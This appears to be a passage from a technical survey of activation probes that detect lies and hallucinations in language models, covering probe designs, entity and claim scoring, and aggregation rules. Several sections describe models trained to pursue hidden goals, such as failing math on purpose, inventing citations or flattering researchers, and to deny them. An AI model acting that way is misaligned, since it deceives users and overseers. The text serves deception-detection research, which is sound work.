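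A simpler method uses the same question without a probe. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" as its next word, and use this "self-report score" as a baseline. Even a model that always outputs "Yes" may give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer.

### Four probe designs

All four designs read activations from six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. They differ in how many tokens they read and how they combine the activations. The table gives each design's size for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, and its AUROC on 5,000 FIBS transcripts held out of training. For the two ensembles, the AUROC is the average across their six single-layer probes.

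| Design | Tokens read | How it computes the score | Trained parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last token | A weighted sum at each layer, then the average over layers | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | Last token | A small neural network at each layer, then the average over layers | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| EFC | Final question and reply | Joins the layers, then uses the averages of the features and how they vary together across tokens | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
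| Axial | Final question and reply | A small transformer that links tokens to one another and then layers to one another | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The two designs that read several tokens did much better on transcripts like those in training, but on new material their advantage depended on the test. In the exam experiment, the researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. The axial probe then caught 53% to 97% of the lies on all but two of the models, with false positive rates of 0% to 7%. The two ensembles caught at most 42% when the model's reasoning was left out. The two exceptions were Qwen3.5-2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano, the models that use the fewest parameters per token. On these, the axial and EFC probes flagged at least 20% of honest answers and sometimes nearly all of them, so a threshold set on the training data can fail badly on other data.

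The probes also did about as well as text-only monitors, or better, at spotting AI agents secretly pursuing a harmful goal.

### The same denial from two models

The most direct test of whether a probe can detect lies that the text doesn't reveal uses two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denials are lies. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader can't tell which denials are false. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on the training data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

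This pair was an especially favorable case. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models, each a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about other models' goals, and trained a separate probe on FIBS for each model. The table shows how well the axial probe and the self-report score separated false denials from true ones. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of at most 2%.

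| Hidden behavior | Probe AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report AUROC | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 | 89% |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 28% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 43% |
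| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 74% |
| Fails math questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 6% |

In the median case, the probe caught 40% of the lies and the self-report score caught 39%, so the probe had no overall advantage over asking the model and reading its word probabilities. The test included only lies where the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden goal. Lies without such a clear sign of knowledge may be harder to detect.

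The model with the fictional cloud company serves as a control because it has the goal only when its system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For free users it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The probe can't have told them apart by recognizing a particular model or a suspicious question, since both were the same in each case.

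The probe nearly failed on the model that does badly on math in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of this behavior just before the question. They take this as evidence that the model may not believe it has the goal until the text shows the model acting on it. But the wrong answer in the example is also evidence of the behavior in the transcript, so the probe may instead have detected a contradiction with the text more easily.

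Seven of the eight models come from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.75 on them. In the closest comparison, the axial probe reached 0.94. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so roughly half or more of the improvement came from the probe's design.

### Politically sensitive questions

Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 open-ended questions on such subjects to five Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, none of which had been trained to lie for an experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood.

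All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The self-report score was less consistent, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.0 on Kimi K3. The threshold again mattered a lot on Kimi K3. At a threshold set on the training data, the axial and EFC probes flagged all of its deceptive answers and none of the honest ones, while the MLP ensemble flagged 43% of the deceptive answers and the linear ensemble only 17%.

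These results cover only the clearest cases. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if Claude rated it above 90 out of 100, and as honest only if Claude rated it below 10. They left out the rest, which made up 81% to 92% of each model's answers. That group could well include many long answers that mix accurate statements with official claims.

The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so differences in subject matter may have made the task easier. Claude judged whether the answers were false, which doesn't establish that the model that gave them knew they were false.

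### What the score says about version B

In version B of Ruth Alder's biography, the model gives 1931 as the year of her degree to fit the prompt, although it has learned that the correct year is 1934. The other 19 claims are true. A whole-passage probe should give this biography a high score, but there are reasons to doubt it will.

The standard probe averages its token scores over the whole answer. The average will be high if the model's activations show an intention to mislead throughout the biography. But if they show it only in the 20 tokens of claim 12, averaging over all 400 tokens shrinks the signal to a twentieth of its size.

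The follow-up question avoids this average because the FIBS probes then read only the activations at "Did you respond truthfully?" and the reply, not those at the biography's tokens. These activations can carry information about everything before them. But the probes can detect one wrong date only if it affects the activations for a question about the whole answer. If the other 19 claims are true, the biography is mostly truthful, and the activations at "Yes." may not closely resemble those of a lie.

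FIBS contains training examples with this problem. In one group of transcripts, the researchers altered ordinary assistant answers, usually by changing a fact, date or number. One of these answers says a lamp has a 100-watt bulb, although the user's text says 150, and the assistant repeats the false figure when the user asks for the exact wattage. Another group contains short how-to answers with planted errors. One gives otherwise sensible advice on treating a cough but says honey is safe for infants. However, the AUROC of 0.998 on held-out transcripts covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how well the probe handles these cases.

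None of the results above gives the recall for long answers with exactly one lie among many true claims. The closest match may be a "deception dilution" dataset, as Natarajan and colleagues call it, from a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues. Natarajan and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions respond to spurious cues.

The published examples suggest that most tested answers were either short or misleading in their main point. The denials of hidden goals are a few sentences long. The exam answer is several paragraphs long, but it supports the wrong option throughout. The median FIBS transcript has 568 tokens, which is longer than Alder's biography, but that count includes the system prompt, the user's messages and all earlier replies. The how-to answers were written from summaries of 15 to 150 words.

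Even if recall on long answers matched the median in the hidden-goal test, a flag would be weak evidence of a lie. Suppose 10 of 1,000 biographies contain a lie, and the probe flags 40% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 4 biographies that contain a lie and about 20 that don't, so only about one in six flagged biographies would contain one.

A correct flag on version B also wouldn't show which of the 20 claims is the lie. The standard probe does compute a score for every token before it averages them. But a high score at one word doesn't mean that this word is false, because every token of a deceptive training text has the same label, including tokens in a statement that is true so far.

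The follow-up question could be narrower, such as "Is the year you gave for her degree correct?" About half of the follow-up questions in FIBS were written for a specific conversation, so the probes have been exposed to questions of this kind. But someone would first have to list the claims to ask about, which is the same extraction step that claim-by-claim verification needs.

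## Probes that score words, entities and claims

A probe must score units smaller than the whole answer to show which part of a long answer is false. Researchers have built probes that score single tokens, entities such as names and dates, or complete claims. The unit determines how early a monitor can flag an error, which errors it can catch and what its accuracy figures mean.

### Why names, dates and citations

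Obeso and colleagues' probe scores entities because they have clear boundaries in the text. If "1931" is wrong, every token in it can be labeled "hallucinated". Claims are harder to match to tokens, because splitting an answer into claims and decontextualizing them changes the wording. Splitting also has to wait until the sentence is finished, while a probe can score a date as soon as the model has written it. Checking entities should still catch many factual errors, since a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity.

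For training text, Obeso and colleagues used the 2,280 questions in the existing LongFact set and wrote a set ten times larger, LongFact++, which covers specialized topics, biographies, court cases and research questions that ask for citations. In every prompt, they requested as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to make some up. Half of the spans that Claude labeled as entities were no longer than five tokens, and the most common kinds of entity were dates, people and organizations.

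For each token *i*, the linear probe computes *p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*), where *h*ᵢ is the token's activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest *p*ᵢ among its tokens.

### Training on the highest-scoring token

A label covers the whole entity, but often only part of the entity is wrong. If the correct year is 1934, for example, only the last digit of the span "in 1931" is wrong. Training the probe to give every token in the span a high score would teach it to flag correct tokens too.

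Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss over each span's highest score).

Both parts use the logistic loss, −ln *p* for a false item and −ln(1 − *p*) for a true one. Suppose the year is wrong and the tokens "in", "19" and "31" score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Scored separately, the tokens add 1.61 + 1.20 + 0.22 = 3.03 to the loss, mostly from the harmless "in" and "19". The span's highest score adds only 0.22. If the year were correct, the highest score would instead add −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61, so a single high score in a true entity can add a large loss.

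ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The first part gives the probe plenty of examples to start from, and the second later concentrates the probe's scores on the most informative token. In the first part, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, because the other tokens are far more numerous.

### Adapting the model as well as the probe

A linear probe can only use what the model's activations already contain. The stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the weights of the layers below the probe. These change the activations so that true and false entities are easier to separate, but they can also change what the model writes.

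To limit this, training can penalize the adapted model for predicting text poorly, or for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original model's (the KL penalty). The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions.

| Probe | AUROC on LongFact | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
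|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, weak text-prediction penalty | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The strong KL penalty keeps almost all of the gain in detection with no visible loss of quality, but most published LoRA results use the weak text-prediction penalty, which made this model's answers clearly worse. Anyone who wants those detection scores from a model in use should choose the KL version or run the adapted model as a separate monitor.

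### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty: perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many tokens. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, and TriviaQA contains short trivia questions. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, each solution's score is the highest score among its tokens. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

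| Method | LongFact AUROC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC | MATH AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no HealthBench medical questions and no mathematics, so the probes learned more than the style of the LongFact answers. The TriviaQA scores overstate every method's performance, because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

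The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. The researchers cut the answer off just before each entity, had the model write ten short continuations, and measured how much their meanings varied. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this design because continuations can change the subject. Their question-based version might have done better.

A false positive rate of 10% also produces many false alarms when few entities are false. Suppose an answer contains 50 entities, 5 of them false. With 72% recall, the LoRA probe would flag an average of 3.6 false entities and 4.5 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If 15 of the 50 were false, it would flag 10.8 false entities and 3.5 true ones, and about three quarters of its flags would be right. The probe is therefore much more useful on a model that makes many errors than on one that makes few.

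Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's score passed 0.5 and replacing it with an admission of ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, the probe prevented about 45 wrong answers but removed about 12 of the 21 correct ones. They consider this loss too large for practical use.

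### Short answers are not enough for training

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, since each has one fact to check against a known answer. But linear probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Adding more short examples raised their score but did not close the gap. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered AUROC by less than 0.05.

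Obeso and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, not the probe, which was the same in both cases. In a trivia answer, the probe only has to classify one entity in a predictable place. A long answer has dozens of entities that depend on earlier text, and the probe has to distinguish the false ones from true ones nearby.

### Real names in a false relation

Some false statements contain no false entity. Suppose the biography says that the builder Tallis & Sons sued Ruth Alder's firm over the cost of a bridge, when in fact her firm sued the builder. Both companies exist and took part in the lawsuit, and only their roles are wrong.

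The labeling instructions partly address this problem by requiring that a correct entity also fit the sentence, so a real university that Alder never attended should be labeled false. But when the error lies in the verb or in the order of the names, no single entity should be labeled false. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase instead, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the election may not have happened. Many of the longest labeled spans came from errors of this kind.

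If Claude marks nothing, the false relation is treated as ordinary text in training and isn't counted as an error in the test. The recall of 72% therefore doesn't measure how well the probe catches such errors. A token-level probe also scores "Tallis & Sons" before the model has written "sued", so the activations there can't show who sued whom. The probe could flag the error at the end of the sentence, but only if its training had included enough labels on such phrases.

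### Finding the entities before judging them

In these tests, the probe received a list of entities to score. A deployed monitor has no such list, and the AUROC doesn't count false alarms on other words. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training two probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B, using the LongFact++ questions. One finds the entities by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before. The other takes the activations across an entity, weights the tokens by learned importance and estimates the chance that the entity is hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels using web searches.

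The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. When the first probe located the entities instead, 85% of the second probe's flags were correct, but it flagged only 56% of the hallucinated entities. The first probe may not account for the whole shortfall, because the probes in this test also ran on a version of Gemma that had received further training, and the threshold of 0.7 was not tuned for the test.

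The main purpose of the work is the further training. After a probe flags something the model wrote, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and two more probes reward good retractions and corrections. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as measured by the same Gemini pipeline that had labeled the training data. With an average of about 64 entities per answer, paying Gemini to judge every attempt during training would have cost roughly 90 times as much as using the probes.

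### Splitting the answer, then probing each claim

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, combined claim decomposition with activation probing. Their method keeps the first half of a claim-by-claim pipeline and replaces the search with a probe:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the finished answer into self-contained claims and records which words each came from.
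2. A language model, either the one that wrote the answer or a smaller one, reads each claim by itself.
3. The probe takes the activations at the claim's last token and estimates the probability that the claim is true.
4. The system colors the original words according to this score.

In one example, a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin calls him a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The probe gives this false claim a 48% chance of being true.

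By the last token, the model has processed the whole claim, including how its parts are related, so the probe should detect the reversed lawsuit in Alder's biography if the model has learned who sued whom. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the last token reached a validation AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 on the token before it and 0.55 on the first token.

One drawback is that the probe no longer uses activations from when the model wrote the answer. They come from reading a rewritten claim without the original prompt, so they can't contain anything about why the model wrote it. Mistakes in splitting the answer into claims also carry over to the probe, and the method can't flag anything before the answer is finished. Han and colleagues note that it also ignores connections between claims, although an error in one often makes an error in the next more likely.

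The probes were trained on claims about varied LongFact topics, with labels from web searches, and tested on biographies of 30 people, with labels based on Wikipedia. The table's middle column shows results for biographies written by the same model that processed the claims. The last column shows results for biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, whose activations are not public.

| Model reading the claims | AUROC, its own biographies | AUROC, GPT-4o-mini's biographies |
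|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Probes on larger models did better, but the gain is small on biographies the models wrote themselves, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01. The gain may come from training data, because the probe on the smallest model learned from 1,531 claims and the probe on the largest from 4,469. The last column is a cleaner comparison because every probe judged the same biographies, and the gain is more than twice as large there.

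In the same tests, the probes outperformed semantic entropy and roughly matched graph methods that need the model to generate several new answers, while using about a hundredth of the computation. The probes did better when trained on varied claims. When Han and colleagues swapped the training and test sets, training on biographies and testing on the varied topics, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

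### Four approaches on the same claims

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared probing with other ways of using a model to judge claims without a search. They had Llama 3 8B answer the LongFact questions and split its answers into claims. They labelled the claims using Google search results, counting a claim as hallucinated only if the results contradicted it.

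The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The probe is a small neural network that takes the model's activations as input. Fine-tuning instead trains LoRA adapters so that the model outputs "True" or "False" in response to a claim.

| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability that the claim is correct | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Compare with 20 new answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 69.1% | 71.9% |
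| Ask for "True" or "False" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Ask for reasoning, then "True" or "False" | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning with explanations and extra questions | 79.6% | 80.9% |

Asking the model for a probability worked badly because it tended to give false claims high probabilities too. Letting it reason before answering did about as well as the probe on LongFact and required no labeled training data. Fine-tuning beat the probe by one to two points, a small difference for a test set of a few hundred claims. But the order was the same for the three other models tested, including Llama 3.1 70B, where the probe reached 79.4% and fine-tuning 80.6%.

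The method in the last row adds an explanation based on the search results to each label in the training data, and also turns each claim into a question with the correct answer. For the false claim about Alder's degree, the model would learn to answer "When did Ruth Alder earn her degree?" with 1934. To check that the gain didn't come only from having more examples, Qin and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased claims instead. It reached 76.8% on LongFact, compared with 79.6% for the method in the last row.

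The probe depended more on familiar material than fine-tuning did. When trained on LongFact and tested on biographies, the probe scored 71.1%, below the 72.3% that the untrained model scored by answering "True" or "False", while fine-tuning scored 74.7%. A probe can therefore lose its lead over simple prompting when the subject changes, although the entity probes still performed well on medical questions.

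Obeso and colleagues asked each model, within the original conversation, whether a given sentence contained a hallucination. On long answers, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models to judge their own text raised it only marginally. Qin and colleagues may have had a different outcome because they gave the model a self-contained claim, while the sentences in Obeso and colleagues' test often depended on the text around them.

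### Why token probabilities failed on claims

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities the model assigned to its own words could separate true claims from false ones. They located the original wording of 223 true and 223 false claims, then tried averages over all tokens as well as the least probable one, three or five tokens. They did the same with entropy. None of these measures was reliably better than guessing. In the entity tests, however, perplexity and entropy reached an AUROC of about 0.71 on the same set of questions, well above chance.

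The probability a model assigns to a word reflects the choice of wording as well as the choice of facts. After "She earned her degree in", the model could continue with a year, a subject or a city, so a low probability may only mean that several true continuations were possible. Once the model has begun to write a year, uncertainty about the digits is more likely to be uncertainty about the fact. Averaging the probabilities over a claim mixes the two kinds of uncertainty and includes many words, such as "the" and "of", that carry no information about either.

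This can't be the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues repeated the test using only the tokens related to entities and again found nothing useful. Several differences between the studies could account for the rest:

- A claim can contain several entities, and the least probable one need not be the false one. The entity tests compare each entity's uncertainty with its own label.
- Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if the search merely fails to confirm it. Obscure details are hard to confirm and also tend to be improbable, so uncertainty predicts these labels better than it predicts contradictions.
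- A weak signal is easy to miss. The claim test was small, and its results are histograms rather than AUROC figures. On the medical questions, perplexity reached only 0.64 even for entities.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The failure concerns output probabilities, but the probe that Qin and colleagues trained on the same model's activations reached 74.4% on LongFact claims.

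### Reading another model's text

A probe can check an answer using activations from a different model that reads the finished text. When Obeso and colleagues tested LoRA probes this way on five models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the same probe achieved on its own model's text. Larger reading models gave better results, and results for every reading model were worse on text written by larger models. This fits the idea that a small model can't recognize a true statement about something it never learned.

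Claim probes can also check text written by a different model, though they did less well on text from PerplexityAI. On biographies written by Llama 3.1 405B, probes on the 8B and 70B models reached an AUROC of 0.77, slightly above the 0.76 of the probe on the 405B model. On older, human-labeled biographies, the probe on the 8B model reached 0.73 for InstructGPT, 0.70 for ChatGPT and 0.63 for PerplexityAI, and the probe on the 70B model did worse on all three. PerplexityAI could search the web, so its text may contain more facts that the probed model could not have learned in training.

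*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tests whether a probe on another model can detect hallucinations better than a probe on the model that wrote the text. The probes flag the first token of each hallucinated span. They are scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged across recall levels. Guessing scores no higher than the share of tokens that begin a hallucination, which was 0.024 in the main test. On text written by the small model SmolLM2, a probe on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.47, while the best probe on SmolLM2 itself scored 0.38.

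Because Gemma 2 is the more capable model, another test used SmolLM2 to read text by the larger Mistral 7B. The best probe on SmolLM2 scored 0.24, and the best on Mistral itself scored 0.22. The test included only 57 hallucinated spans and one training run, and two of the five probe designs scored higher on Mistral. This is weak evidence that an outside reader is better, but together with the other results it suggests that these probes can get most of the information they use from a model that only reads the text. A company could therefore use an open model to monitor a closed one.

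### Scores for different units cannot be ranked

The entity probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on LongFact, and the best claim probe has an AUROC of 0.77 on biographies. These scores do not show that entities are the better unit, because an AUROC measures how well a detector ranks the true and false items in one particular set, and entities and claims form different sets.

The same probe can get a higher AUROC when the test includes more easy tokens. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.87 on the tokens inside entities, and someone then tests it on every token in the answer. If 80% of the true tokens are ordinary words that always score below the false ones, the AUROC becomes 0.2 × 0.87 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.97.

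*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes on hidden states score lower when they have to locate individual hallucinated tokens than when they judge a whole response.

In Gupta and Buscaldi's results, which task looks easier depends on the measure. Their simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.90 for the first tokens of hallucinations and 0.72 for the tokens that continue them. The area under the precision-recall curve reverses the order, at 0.33 for first tokens and 0.46 for continuing tokens. First tokens are so rare that false flags outnumber correct ones even at a small false positive rate, whereas continuing tokens make up 27% of the text.

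The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a newer probe is an advance. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported that the AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5 7B. They scored tokens, whereas Obeso and colleagues scored entities when they measured 0.84 with a linear probe and 0.89 with LoRA on the same model. Liang and Wang's own comparison uses the same unit for both probes, but it is doubtful because their accuracy figures are identical to their AUROC figures in every row. The two measures would almost never agree to four decimal places, so at least one column is probably wrong.

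*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports token-level F1 at a fixed threshold. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning.

A fair comparison would give every method the same answers and labeled claims. The entity probe could score a claim by the highest score among its entities, and the claim probe could score the claim directly. The test would have to include claims that name real entities and are wrong only about how they are related, because the claim probe should have its largest advantage on these. Neither Obeso and colleagues nor Han and colleagues ran such a test.

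## Turning many scores into one verdict

A token-level probe returns 400 scores for Ruth Alder's biography, and claim-by-claim verification returns 20 labels. To decide whether to show the biography or send it for review, a monitor uses an aggregation rule to combine the scores or labels into one number, which it compares with a threshold. Some rules measure how accurate an answer is overall, while others detect whether it contains any falsehood. A biography with 19 true claims and one false one is 95% accurate, so the first kind of rule could pass it while the second kind should flag it.

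### Rules for claims

Suppose a verifier labels *S* claims supported and *U* claims unsupported. The simplest rule is the supported share,

*P* = *S* / (*S* + *U*).

This measures overall accuracy, as FActScore does. Version A of the biography, where only the year of Alder's degree is wrong, gets 19/20, or 95%. An answer with only two claims, both true, gets 100%.

Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, wanted a score that very short answers could not win. They combined the supported share with *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the number of supported claims that would satisfy a reader. They call *R* recall, although it has nothing to do with the recall of a detector. The combined score is

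F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

or zero if the answer has no supported claims. If *K* is 20, version A scores 0.95 and the two-claim answer scores 0.18. If *K* is 40, version A drops to 0.63, so scores with different values of *K* are not comparable. Padding an answer with trivial claims can still raise its score.

Neither score is suited to finding a single lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a whole response by whether it contains at least one knowing falsehood, which calls for a rule that flags the answer if any claim fails. If the verifier gives each claim a confidence instead of a label, the equivalent rule flags the answer when the lowest confidence is below a threshold. If claim 12 has a confidence of 0.20 and the other 19 have 0.95, the minimum is 0.20, but the average is still 0.91.

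Multiplying the claims' confidence scores is also a way to estimate whether the answer contains any falsehood. If the scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent, the product is the probability that every claim is true. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses such a product, but only as an idealized benchmark.

Bouchard and colleagues tested several rules for combining their claim scores. Averaging the scores from claim-response entailment gave a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of correct claims in biographies. Across their scoring methods, using the minimum instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But this test measured overall accuracy, and they suggest the minimum may be preferable in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

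When the falsehoods are honest mistakes, such a rule can flag too many answers to be useful. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies had no false or unverifiable claims, so even a perfect detector would have flagged the rest. Lies should be much rarer, so a flag for a single lie would be more informative.

### Rules for token scores

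Let *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ be a probe's scores for the *n* tokens of an answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of five rules, which look like this in their simplest form:

- Mean: (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.
- Maximum: the highest of the *n* scores.
- Moving average: *m*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*m*ⱼ₋₁, starting from *m*₀ = 0. The answer's score is the highest *m*ⱼ. With α = 0.5, the current token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.
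- Attention-weighted mean: *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weight *a*ⱼ is exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Here *h*ⱼ is the token's activation vector, and *q* is a vector that the probe learns in training, so it can give some tokens more weight than others.
- Highest window mean: the highest value of (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ₊₉) / 10 over all runs of ten neighboring tokens.

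Suppose the 20 tokens of the false claim in version A score 0.9 and the other 380 score 0.1. The table compares this biography with a clean one where every token scores 0.1 and another clean one where a single stray token scores 0.95. For the attention-weighted mean, suppose also that the probe gives each high-scoring token ten times the weight of any other.

| Rule | Clean | One false claim | Clean, one stray token |
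|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving average | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.525 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.185 |

The mean comes closest to measuring overall accuracy, since it reflects how much of the text looks false. The false claim raises it by only 0.04. Clean passages don't all score exactly 0.10, because they differ in topic and style, so an increase of a few hundredths can easily be hard to distinguish from normal variation, a problem called dilution.

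Taking the maximum token score is the token-level equivalent of flagging an answer if any claim fails. The 380 ordinary tokens don't affect the result, but the clean passage with a stray high-scoring token scores higher than the passage with a real error.

The window separates the two passages best only because the example assumes that all 20 tokens of the false claim score high. If only the token "31" in "1931" scored 0.9, the highest window mean would be 0.18, just below the 0.185 from the stray token. Kramár and colleagues use windows with probes trained on whole inputs. Obeso and colleagues' entity probe learns to concentrate its score on the most informative token, so averaging over a window would lose much of its signal.

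### What averaging costs in practice

*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows dilution in a real answer. Its method uses the model's token probabilities instead of a probe. It averages them within each pair of neighboring words and scores the answer by the least confident pair. One long answer contained an unsupported statement that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. The method ranked this answer as riskier than 99.9% of the test set, with "opposed Indian" as the least confident pair. Perplexity, which averages over the whole answer, put it at only the 39.5th percentile.

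The best window size depended on the texts. On four sets of mostly short answers, the AUROC was 0.81 with single words, 0.80 with pairs and 0.75 with runs of five words. On 899 longer responses from the RAGTruth dataset, the order reversed, with 0.37 for single words, 0.59 for pairs and 0.62 for runs of five. Using the sentence with the lowest average confidence raised the AUROC to 0.67. Longer texts contain more rare but correct words, and a rule that relies on one word can wrongly flag any of them as an error.

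For probes, the closest test on long answers is *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026). The probe converts each token's activations into 256 learned features, takes either the mean or the maximum of each feature across all tokens, and computes one score from the result. Different tokens can supply the maximum for different features, so this isn't the same as taking the highest token score. Fujikawa and Sato also tested HaMI, an earlier method that scores every token and averages the highest tenth of the scores. In the biography, HaMI's rule would give 0.50 with the false claim and 0.12 with the stray token.

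The table shows the AUROC for detecting answers that contain hallucinations. The prompts came from LongFact, and each answer could have up to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Probe on last token | Mean of features | Highest tenth of token scores | Maximum of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.788 |

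The maximum did best on all three models, but its lead over the mean ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. The two larger models had only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers in their training data, so these figures are uncertain. GPT-5 mini supplied the labels without using search, and its mistakes may favor one rule over another.

Averaging can dilute the training signal as well as the final score. If only *s* of an answer's *T* tokens carry a signal, the analysis by Fujikawa and Sato implies that the training signal from that answer is on the order of *T*/*s* times stronger with the maximum than with the mean. For 20 tokens out of 400, the factor is 20.

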